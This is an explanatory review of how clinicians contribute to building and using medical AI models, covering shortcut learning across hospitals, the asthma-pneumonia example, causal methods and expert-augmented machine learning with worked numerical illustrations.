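# Clinical experts in the making and use of medical AI: effects on credibility, performance on new patients, and the comparison with full automation

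## Where clinicians enter a medical AI system, and why models fail on new patients

A medical AI system is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, blood results or a doctor's notes, and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested treatment. Most current systems use machine learning, in which developers fit the program, usually called a model, to thousands or millions of past cases with recorded answers instead of writing its rules by hand. Clinicians (doctors, nurses and others who treat patients) can take part while developers are building the model and after a hospital starts using it.

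People disagree about how much clinicians should do in building and using medical AI. Some want developers to build clinical knowledge into the model. Others think it matters more that a clinician reviews the model's output before it affects the patient. Still others think both roles should shrink as systems improve, because expert time is expensive and experts make mistakes too. The answer depends on whether expert input improves results on new patients, whether it makes a model credible to clinicians, and whether a clinician with AI does better than AI alone. People often cite findings about building models as evidence about using them, and vice versa.

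### Building the model and using its output

During development, clinicians can help choose the question, such as whether to predict death or the need for a hospital bed. They can also help choose the features, which are the facts about each patient that go into the model, and the labels, which are the recorded answers it learns to reproduce. Pedersen, Verspoor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology* that even a simple label such as "seizure" or "no seizure" takes clinical experience to record reliably. Once a model has learned from the data, clinicians can inspect what it learned and object to it. Expert-augmented machine learning (EAML), for instance, weakens or removes learned rules on which clinicians and the data disagree.

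Once a model is in use, the clinician sees one patient at a time and the model usually doesn't change. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinician's work at this stage as validating, refining or overriding the model's recommendations.

Nagarajan, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Economics and Equity of Large Language Models*, separate the two roles by asking whether experts with an AI resource can reach better insights than experts without one, and whether a model with expert feedback can perform and generalise better than a model without it. To generalise is to work on patients, hospitals, devices or years that were absent from the training data. A yes to one question doesn't settle the other. For example, a radiologist might greatly improve a model by correcting its labels but add nothing by checking its answers.

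"Human-in-the-loop" describes a design in which a person's judgement is a required step, but that step may fall in development or in use, so the term is only informative when the stage is also given. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review based on 134 studies, apply it to human input anywhere from development to governance, while Olawade and colleagues mostly mean the review of output.

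### From advice to full automation

Involvement in use comes in degrees, and most of them have a familiar counterpart outside medicine.

| Arrangement in use | Everyday example | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| The person works unaided | A driver finds the way from memory | A radiologist reads an X-ray without software |
| The machine advises and the person decides | A satnav proposes a route and the driver picks the turn | Software marks a suspicious spot and the radiologist writes the report |
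| The machine prepares an action and waits for approval (human-in-the-loop) | A banking app holds a transfer until the customer confirms it | Software proposes a drug dose and a nurse must sign for it |
| The machine acts while a person watches and can step in (human-on-the-loop) | Cruise control holds the speed until the driver brakes | Software orders the queue of scans and a radiologist can reorder it |
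| The machine acts and nobody reviews the case (full automation) | A spam filter deletes a message that the recipient never sees | Software clears a normal X-ray and no clinician opens it |

One hospital can fit several rows at once. Under deferral, for example, the system sends a case to a clinician when the clinician is likely to do better than the model, and handles the rest itself. Requiring a clinician's signature does not guarantee meaningful review, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. If a nurse signs every proposed dose, the ward is effectively in the bottom row.

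### Expert systems and the idea of augmentation

Clinicians supplied almost all the content of the first medical AI programs during development. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits looked back on these "expert systems" in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), after the early enthusiasm had faded. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, stored expertise as If–Then rules. One rule was to find the best treatment if the patient had an organism that needed treatment. To determine whether there was one, the program looked for further rules, and so on down a chain. It accepted a conclusion when a numerical score passed a threshold.

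Rule-based systems worked tolerably for finding faults in telephone lines and poorly for internal medicine. Whoever wrote the rules had to foresee how each would interact with all the others, and adding new rules disrupted old ones in ways that were hard to fix. The rules also recorded what experts did but not why. Schwartz and his co-authors observed that by 1987 nearly all the successes of rule-based systems were outside medicine, where a missed fault does less harm than a missed diagnosis.

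Other programs, of which INTERNIST-1 is the best known, compared the patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases. These profiles took a lot of labour to build. Miller, who joined the INTERNIST-1 project as a medical student in 1973, reports in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that a contributor typically spent two to four weeks of full-time work on the literature for a single disease. The knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years by the time he wrote. When a colleague designed a version that could represent severity and the course of an illness over time, the project's senior physician, Jack Myers, replied that he did not have "another person-century of work left in his lifetime". Machine learning removed most of this labour by fitting models directly to patient records, but it also removed the step in which an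 expert vouched for each entry.

The case for keeping people at the point of use has a separate origin in the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a research programme for using computers to make people better at solving problems. It describes an architect designing a house at a screen with a computer "clerk". The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart treated the trained person and their tools, language and methods as one system to improve, so training was part of the design. This approach is now called intelligence augmentation, which means designing AI to improve a person's decisions instead of replacing the person.

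In 2009, Charles Friedman proposed that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted, and half-seriously called this the "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics. It has no proof and works more as a goal for the field than as a theorem. It also doesn't compare the assisted person with the computer alone, a comparison that matters a great deal now. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026), a viewpoint article without data, proposes a stronger claim, that a health system which keeps improving how people and AI work together will outperform either alone. This claim could be false even if Friedman's is true, because the computer might do best on its own.

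### How developers test a model

A model can score well on the cases it learned from by fitting their quirks, so developers divide their data. They fit the model to a training set, adjust its settings on a second portion, and measure its final performance on a separate test set. Medical papers often call the second portion the "validation" set, which confuses readers who take validation to mean proof that something works. Pedersen and colleagues say developers commonly use 60 to 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 to 40 per cent for testing.

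The source of the test cases matters more than their number. An internal test set comes from the same source as the training data, while an external one comes from a different hospital, device or period. The usual score on either is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

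A toy example shows how a model's AUC can fall from one hospital to another. Suppose a model rates chest X-rays for pneumonia by adding the cloudiness of the lungs, from 0 to 10, to a bonus of 5 points if the picture came from a portable scanner. Hospital A uses its portable scanner only for patients too ill to leave their beds. Its two pneumonia patients have cloudiness 6 and 4, and both had the portable scan, so they score 11 and 9. Its two patients without pneumonia have cloudiness 5 and 2 and walked to the X-ray room, so they score 5 and 2. In all four pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without, the one with pneumonia scores higher, so the AUC is 1. Hospital B has four patients with the same lungs but uses portable scanners for everybody. Now the pneumonia patients score 11 and 9 and the others 10 and 7. The pneumonia patient with 9 ranks below the patient without pneumonia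 who has 10, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC drops to 0.75.

The change between the two hospitals is a distribution shift, meaning that patients, measurement, coding or treatment differ between the training data and later data. The scanner bonus worked at hospital A because of a confounder, a factor that influences both a model's input and the outcome, so that the input predicts the outcome without causing it. Here the confounder is how ill the patient is, which affects both the choice of scanner and the chance of pneumonia.

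### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks, models made of many layers of simple adjustable units, to detect pneumonia. A network trained at Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. A network trained at the NIH reached 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. In three of five such comparisons, networks did significantly better on new patients from the hospitals where they were trained than on patients from elsewhere. The two comparisons without a clear drop both involved Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia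 cases, too few to rule out a drop.

Pooling data from two hospitals can make a model seem more accurate than it is. A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals helps explain the gap. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH, so sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, partly by using the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right.

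To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. The network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana when 5 per cent of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough, again because of the 39 cases, but the rise in the internal score plainly did not come from reading lungs better.

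The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand. Performance can also drop over time. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 classifier that scored 0.76 on its original test set and 0.67 on a second set collected at the same institution almost a year later.

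The 2018 networks were adapted from models for everyday photographs and worked on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, so their scores are not a measure of current systems. Their use of shortcuts still matters because the internal test did not reveal it. The problem could also be partly corrected. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) trained a classifier to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and it did better at an outside hospital than a standard model. This approach required someone to suspect beforehand that the classifier should ignore the beam's direction.

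### Asthma and pneumonia

External testing catches patterns that fail elsewhere, but it can miss a pattern that holds everywhere and is still the wrong basis for a decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example, which comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight.

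Another method in the same project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Any doctor would find that absurd, but it was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatics also tended to seek care sooner. The rule was still wrong for triage, because a hospital that followed it and sent asthmatics home would have withdrawn the treatment that made them appear low-risk.

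Strictly speaking, the treatment is a mediator rather than a confounder, because it results partly from the asthma and then affects the outcome. More data of the same kind would therefore not help. If other hospitals also rush asthmatics into intensive care, the pattern will pass an external test too. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model scores better on the test set if it learns the pattern. He also thinks the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which needs to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen without that care, and the records contain few untreated asthmatics to learn from, so the correction has to come from medical knowledge outside the dataset.

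The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing that feature and retraining, but they worried that the networks might have learned other problematic patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they received aggressive treatment.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a model that people can read. It has the form

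g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome (here the probability of death), g converts it to a scale on which effects add up, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. A doctor can look at the curve for age or asthma on its own, and can delete it or redraw it. The model scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843. It found the asthma pattern again, and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers came to believe that the old network had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as protective, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Nobody had known at the time, since the rule-learning method had produced no rules about either. That remains a belief about a network nobody could read, and no patient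 came to harm from it, but it suggests the caution was reasonable.

### Accuracy, credibility and acceptance

The asthma model was accurate, meaning that its output closely matched the recorded outcomes, but it lacked credibility. A credible model's stated reasons agree with established clinical knowledge, without loss of accuracy. That last condition is awkward here, because deleting the asthma curve would probably lower the AUC on the old test set, where the mistake improves the score, while making the model safer for deciding whom to admit.

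Acceptance means that clinicians say they trust a model, are willing to adopt it, or use it in practice. It can come from credibility, but also from habit or a hospital's instructions, and automation bias leads clinicians to accept wrong advice. The 1990s project chose logistic regression, which ranked patients less accurately than the neural networks. It had learned the same false rule about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight responsible and change its sign.

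## The case for building clinical expertise into the model

Doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia corrected the asthma rule. People who want to build clinical expertise into the model think such cases are common, because they believe clinicians know a lot that isn't in the database about why patients fall ill and how hospitals collect data. They also believe that causes vary less between hospitals than correlations do. A blocked artery damages the heart in much the same way everywhere, while doctors' habits of testing, prescribing and recording differ between hospitals. If clinicians can identify the patterns that depend on local habits, developers can remove those patterns from the model, and the rest should work on new patients.

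### The argument from stable causes

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, illustrate the argument with a model that diagnoses lung cancer from whether the patient has chest pain and whether they take aspirin. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is missing from the records, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. Aspirin use therefore predicts lung cancer without causing it.

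Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose half of 1,000 patients smoke, and 10 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers have lung cancer. One hospital gives aspirin to 80 per cent of its smokers and 20 per cent of everyone else. Of its 500 aspirin takers, 42 have cancer (8.4 per cent), compared with 18 of the 500 other patients (3.6 per cent). A model trained there will associate aspirin with a higher risk of cancer. If another hospital gives aspirin to half of each group, the cancer rate is 6 per cent with or without it, so aspirin use does not help predict cancer there.

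Deleting aspirin from the inputs doesn't solve this. Where more smokers take aspirin, fewer cancer patients feel pain, so even the meaning of chest pain depends on who gets prescriptions. The solution that Subbaswamy and colleagues propose is to keep both facts but rebuild the prediction from the parts that should stay the same. The probability of cancer is then proportional to

P(T) × P(C | T, A),

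where T is cancer, C is chest pain and A is aspirin. P(T) is how common the cancer is, and P(C | T, A) is how likely a patient's pain, or lack of it, would be with and without cancer, given whether they take aspirin. Neither part involves the hospital's prescribing policy. To get this far, somebody has to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark the parts that differ between hospitals, which usually takes knowledge of the field.

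*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to dementia. Some clinics prescribe donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, only when symptoms are advanced, while others prescribe it at the first signs. A model trained at a clinic that waits would predict from a prescription that severe dementia is near, and would raise false alarms at a clinic that prescribes early. The paper also describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a new hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Someone who knows about the monitors would have to recalibrate the measurements. Giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients, a standard statistical correction, would not help.

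Much of this knowledge concerns record-keeping more than medicine. COVID-19, for example, had no code of its own in the standard international list of diagnoses until April 2020, so records from the first months show pneumonia or respiratory failure instead. A medical coder or an X-ray technician may know such things when a consultant doesn't.

The argument has two weak points. Clinicians can be wrong about causes, and Butler and colleagues accept that causal diagrams of real systems are often mistaken or incomplete. A pattern can also be useful at the next hospital without being causal, and removing it then makes the model perform worse there. Only testing the idea on data can show how much either problem matters.

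### How expert-augmented machine learning works

Expert-augmented machine learning (EAML) collects clinicians' knowledge without asking them to draw a diagram. A computer finds patterns in patient records, and clinicians then judge those patterns (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, 2019). This reverses the old expert systems, in which people had to think of every rule themselves.

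The patterns come from RuleFit, a method that co-author Jerome Friedman published with Bogdan Popescu in 2008. It first uses a technique called boosting to build many small decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the patient. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Every route through a tree then becomes an if-then rule. One example in the paper is "age over 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". A patient who meets all three conditions gets a 1 for that rule, and everyone else gets a 0.

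Boosting produces far more rules than anyone could read, so RuleFit passes them to LASSO, a form of regression that gives each rule a weight and penalizes the total size of the weights. Rules that contribute little get a weight of zero and drop out. The final prediction is a baseline plus the weights of all the rules that the patient fits. In an illustration from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), one rule adds 1.2 to the risk score of patients over 60 who have a certain type of chest pain and a certain pattern on a heart tracing. The same work warns that readable rules can still mislead if they capture spurious patterns. The asthma rule was readable, but a doctor was still needed to recognize the problem with it.

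EAML makes that objection a routine step. Clinicians see each surviving rule as a group of patients, with the group's typical age, blood pressure and so on next to the figures for all patients. They rate the group's risk of death from 1 (much lower than that of all patients) to 5 (much higher). They don't see how many of the group died, so they have to rely on their medical knowledge.

Developers then rank the rules from safest to most dangerous, once by the actual death rate and once by the clinicians' average rating, and subtract one rank from the other. The paper is inconsistent about the order of subtraction. Subtracting the clinicians' rank from the death-rate rank gives a negative number when clinicians think the group is in more danger than its death rate suggests, and a positive number when they think it is in less. A large difference in either direction is a reason to distrust the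 rule. In the "hard" version of EAML, developers discard rules whose difference exceeds some limit. In the "soft" version, they keep the rules but penalize the model for relying on them.

### The penalty, with three invented rules

With the simplest penalty that Gennatas and colleagues give, the computer chooses the baseline c₀ and the weights cₖ that minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, c₀ + Σₖ cₖrᵢₖ) + λ Σₖ (|ΔRₖ| / Sₖ) |cₖ|.

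The first sum measures how badly the model fits the patients. In it, yᵢ is what happened to patient i, rᵢₖ is 1 if that patient fits rule k and 0 otherwise, and L is the size of the error. The second sum is the penalty. ΔRₖ is the difference between the two ranks of rule k, and only its size counts. Sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, which is large when they disagree with each other. Dividing by Sₖ gives a rule a heavier penalty when clinicians jointly contradict the data than when their ratings are split.

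The number λ (lambda) sets how much the developers trust the clinicians over the data. If λ is zero, the clinicians have no influence, and if it is very high, only rules with exactly the same rank in both rankings keep any weight.

Suppose there are just three rules, and 12 per cent of all patients die. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the penalty takes λ × |ΔR| / S off the size of each weight and stops at zero. (This is exact only in special cases.)

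| Invented rule | Death rate | Mean rating | S | ΔR (data rank − clinicians' rank) | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = 0.2 | Weight at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: very low blood pressure, little urine | 35% | 4.6 | 0.5 | 3 − 3 = 0 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| B: lowest coma score, normal heart rate | 9% | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| C: alert, high urea in the blood | 18% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2 − 1 = +1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

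Everyone agrees on rule A, so it keeps its full weight. Clinicians firmly contradict the data on rule B, so its penalty grows 2.5 times as fast as λ, and the rule drops out by the time λ reaches 0.4. A patient who fits both A and B then scores 1.2 above the baseline instead of 0.4. Clinicians also place rule C differently than the data does, but their ratings are more scattered, so C keeps a little of its weight. The hard version with a limit of zero would discard both B and C.

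Suppose that B comes from a recording error, while high urea really is dangerous and the clinicians underrate the danger. EAML weakens both rules, because its formula doesn't account for whether the clinicians are right. It weakens C less than B only because the clinicians were unsure about C. If they had all been confidently wrong, C would have disappeared as quickly as B.

The soft version that the researchers actually ran has a gentler penalty,

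λ Σₖ (1 + γ|ΔRₖ| / (Sₖ + 4Sₘₐₓ)) cₖ²,

where Sₘₐₓ is the largest standard deviation of any rule. Every rule now has some penalty, and a second number, γ (gamma), sets the extra charge for contradicting the clinicians. The longer denominator prevents the penalty from becoming infinite when all the clinicians give the same rating. It also means that their disagreement can change the extra charge by at most a fifth. In the invented example, the charge on B would be only about 14 per cent higher than on C, instead of two and a half times as high. So in practice the method took rather little notice of how sure the clinicians were.

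### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

Gennatas and colleagues tried EAML on MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used 24,508 cases from 2001 to 2008 and 17 inputs, such as age, heart rate and urine output, to predict death in hospital. RuleFit and LASSO produced 126 rules. Fifteen clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, each received 100 dollars to rate all the rules, which took them about 41 minutes on average. Together they spent roughly ten hours, far less than the weeks of work behind a single disease profile in INTERNIST-1, although EAML also needs thousands of patient records to produce the rules.

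The groups that clinicians ranked as more dangerous generally had higher death rates. The researchers examined the twelve rules for which the clinicians' rankings and the data differed most, six in each direction, and found two problems with the data.

One concerned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for a patient who doesn't respond at all to 15 for one who is fully alert. Clinicians considered a group with very low scores to be in grave danger, but its death rate was modest. Patients with a breathing tube can't speak and are often sedated, so nobody could assess their responsiveness, and the database recorded the lowest score for them. The researchers worked out who had a tube and found that 19 per cent of the 6,493 patients with one had died, compared with 28 per cent of the 1,236 patients with low scores and no tube. The database's maintainers confirmed the miscoding. According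 to the paper, other researchers had largely ignored it, even though thousands of publications cite the database.

The other problem concerned the ratio of oxygen in a patient's arteries to oxygen in the air they breathe, which is high when the lungs work well. Clinicians rated patients with high ratios as fairly safe, but these patients died more often than expected. The ratio was missing for 54 per cent of patients, 94 per cent of whom had no breathing tube, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. A rule for ratios above about 337 therefore excluded everyone whose ratio was missing, and about 60 per cent of the patients it included had a tube. Above that cut-off, 13 per cent of patients with a tube died, against 4.6 per cent of those without. The clinicians were right that a high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs, but the model used it as a stand-in for having a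 breathing tube, which none of the 17 inputs recorded. Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan had already noticed that filling gaps with the average could cause this sort of error.

The clinicians worked in San Francisco and had no special knowledge of how the Boston hospital kept its records. Knowing what a coma score and an oxygen ratio normally mean was enough to expose both problems, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere.

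But of the twelve rules, the researchers traced six to mistakes by the clinicians and three to problems with the data. In two of the six, clinicians overrated the danger of being around 80 or older for patients in otherwise fairly good condition. In the other four, they underrated high blood levels of urea or bilirubin, both known signs of danger. So among the largest disagreements, EAML reduced the weight of more true patterns than false ones.

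### What happened on later data

The researchers tested the hard version by removing rules in stages, starting with the largest disagreements. This made the model worse on patients held back from the 2001–2008 data, as one would expect, since RuleFit had chosen the rules to fit those data, including the miscoding. They then tested the same models on two parts of MIMIC-III, a later release of the database. One part contained the original patients with some measurements recoded, and the other contained new patients from 2008 to 2012. Removing the rules with the most disagreement improved the AUC on both parts. The soft version gave a similar result.

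Clinicians' input helped only once the data changed, which fits the argument from stable causes well. The benefit disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on MIMIC-III.

Still, this is a modest test of generalisation. All the patients came from one hospital, and the recoded set contained the same people as the training data, so it could test resistance to changes in coding but not performance on unseen patients. The 2008–2012 set is more convincing because it contained new patients and the hospital had switched record software in 2008. The paper also reports no run in which the researchers removed the same number of rules at random, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the clinicians and how much from having a simpler model.

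Removing too many rules also did harm. When only the 53 rules with the closest agreement were left, performance fell on the later data as well. Developers therefore have to decide how many rules to remove, and they can't use held-out patients from the original source to decide, because ignoring the clinicians gives the best performance on those patients. Gennatas and colleagues say that proper use of EAML needs a separate validation set, ideally from another hospital. That is hard to obtain when data from other hospitals are scarce, which is when EAML is meant to help. Some later work has gone beyond one hospital. For example, *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used EAML to predict when children could come off a ventilator.

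The experiment also suggested that clinicians' input can reduce the amount of training data a model needs. When the model used only the rules on which clinicians' judgments fairly closely matched the data, its performance on MIMIC-III levelled off after about 400 training cases, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules, and at a higher AUC. But the rules had come from the much larger training set, and the 400 cases served only to fit their weights, so a small hospital with 400 patients could not have built the model on its own.

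### Letting clinicians rewrite the rules

In EAML, clinicians can only make a rule count for less. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians change the rules. Their system monitors heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen second by second, and warns when dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen is likely within three hours. They trained it on 1,702 intensive-care patients in Guangzhou, China.

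A random forest, a large collection of decision trees, produced 3,198 rules, and LASSO cut these to 389. Three clinicians scored each rule for plausibility. The researchers dropped rules that had the lowest plausibility score and were in the least accurate third. They also dropped rules in which the same vital sign rose and fell at once, which left 180. Fifteen clinicians then reviewed the patients who had triggered each rule and voted on which conditions to change or add. The computer then reset the thresholds.

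This system and EAML treat implausible rules quite differently. A rule that was accurate on the training data but made no medical sense, like the asthma rule, would pass this system's plausibility test, because only inaccurate rules can fail it. The fifteen clinicians at the next step would have to catch it.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on 4,177 patients from MIMIC-III, in another country and with different equipment, which is a harder test than the one in the original EAML study. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of events that the system catches. The expert-augmented system scored 0.53, and the random forest scored 0.48 with its alarm threshold tuned for F1. The expert-augmented system raised fewer false alarms than the tuned forest, but it caught slightly fewer events (1,045 against 1,109 out of 2,529) and typically gave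 20 minutes' warning rather than 40.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to the clinicians. The fair comparison would be with the 389 rules before any clinician saw them, but the study includes that comparison only for the Guangzhou patients, where the F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.56. Part of that rise may come from resetting the thresholds. Some of the co-authors work for Mindray, which made the monitors in Guangzhou.

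### Choosing features by cause

Rating rules is only one way for clinicians to shape a model. The main methods differ in what the clinician has to do and in what goes wrong when the clinician is mistaken.

| Route | What the clinician supplies | If the clinician is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | A list of inputs to keep or leave out | The model loses useful information |
| Monotonic constraints | The direction in which an input may move the risk | The model can't learn a real exception |
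| Directly elicited rules | Verdicts on example cases | There are no patient data to correct the mistake |
| Rating learned rules (EAML) | A risk rating for each group of patients | A true pattern loses weight |
| Correcting explanations | An objection to what the model relied on | The model stops using a real sign of disease |

Choosing features is the oldest of these and applies the argument from stable causes most directly, by giving the model only the causes of the outcome. It has done badly in the largest test so far. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks, about half of them medical, and sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity and diet as only arguable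 causes, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. They then trained models on different sets of features and tested them on a population left out of the training data.

In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were more accurate than models with only the causes, on both new and familiar populations. One task was to predict hospital death from MIMIC-III, where only 5 of 7,491 features qualified as clear causes and 1,445 as arguable ones. Adding known effects of the outcome to the causes also helped. That makes sense for diagnosis, since doctors diagnose from symptoms, which are effects of disease.

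Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the test was unfair. They examined the three tasks with the widest gaps, on income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the supposed causes had an unstable relationship with the outcome, while many other features were stable, so either the features had been sorted incorrectly or there were hidden confounders. In their own simulation, the model with all the features performed best when nothing changed, and the model with only the cause performed best when the effect of the other features was reversed.

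A simplified version of their simulation shows when including a non-causal feature helps. Let the outcome be a causal feature plus s times an unrelated non-causal feature, with s equal to 1 in the training data. A model trained on both features gives the non-causal one a weight of 1, so at a new hospital its prediction is off by (1 − s) times that feature, while a model that leaves it out is off by s times the feature. The model with both features is therefore more accurate whenever s is above one half. By this calculation, developers should drop a non-causal feature only if they expect it to lose more than half its effect, and the shifts that Nastl and Hardt studied were evidently milder than that. Some were also not the kind that worries hospitals. In the diabetes task, for instance, the new population was a different racial group.

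*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why non-causal features can be worth keeping. When an important confounder is missing from the records and differs between places, other features can partly stand in for it. In the Boston data, the oxygen ratio did this for intubation. Weakening the ratio's rules, as EAML does, removes a misleading pattern but also the model's best clue about who had a breathing tube. Adding intubation to the inputs seems a better fix, and the clinicians' objections led the researchers to look for it.

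A hospital can also guard its model against too many shifts. *I-SPEC* (2020) compared models trained at one hospital and tested at several. A model that guarded against every possible shift performed consistently at new hospitals, but it was less accurate at all of them than a model that guarded only against selected shifts. EAML showed the same trade-off when performance fell with only 53 rules left. Guarding against no shifts also caused problems. When researchers trained unprotected models at different hospitals and ran them on the same patients, the models sometimes ranked those patients very differently, with a correlation as low as 0.34.

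Clinicians therefore most need to judge how much a pattern is likely to change from one hospital to the next. In EAML, they instead rate how dangerous a group of patients is, which is easier but only loosely related to whether the pattern will change. The ratings exposed the miscoded coma scores, but they also counted against the urea rules, even though there was no reason to expect those rules to fail at other hospitals.

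### Constraints, elicited rules and corrected explanations

A monotonic constraint requires less from clinicians than a risk rating does, because they state only a direction, for example that predicted risk must never fall as blood urea rises, other things being equal. The training procedure then excludes any model that breaks this condition and estimates from the data how steeply risk rises. Clinicians who underestimate the importance of urea would not harm the model, since they still know that higher urea means higher risk. A constraint on asthma would also have blocked the false rule about pneumonia. The method doesn't suit measurements that are dangerous at both ends, such as body temperature. Clinicians also have to think of each constraint in advance, and nobody would have thought to write one for the way a database codes patients with breathing tubes.

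Clinicians can also supply the whole decision rule, as they did for MYCIN. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) describes a less laborious method, developed to give language models access to unwritten knowledge. The expert judges whole combinations of factors instead of writing separate rules, so they don't have to foresee how the rules will interact. Twenty yes-or-no factors make more than a million combinations, but the expert can skip most of them if improving a factor can never make the verdict worse. Three factors, for example, make eight combinations. If the expert accepts a case in which only the third factor is favourable, the three other cases in which it is favourable must be acceptable too, so one answer settles four of the eight. Grouping factors under broader questions reduces the number of questions further.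 However, the resulting rule is only as good as the expert, and the method fails where factors trade off against each other, as they often do in medicine.

Image models usually have no rules that clinicians can read, so clinicians have to work from an explanation of the model's output, such as a map of the areas that affected it most. In skin cancer, for example, dermatologists often draw on the skin next to a suspicious mole before photographing it, and a model can learn to recognise the pen marks. Butler and colleagues point out that marking habits differ between doctors and institutions, while the way a cancer changes the skin does not. Once somebody has spotted the problem, developers can paint out the marks in the training images and retrain, or train on images from several hospitals with different habits. Painting out the marks also tests whether the model relied on them, because its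 answers will change if it did. Developers then have to check that enough information remains for a diagnosis. They can also build the image model around clinical concepts from the start, so that clinicians can inspect the findings behind each diagnosis.

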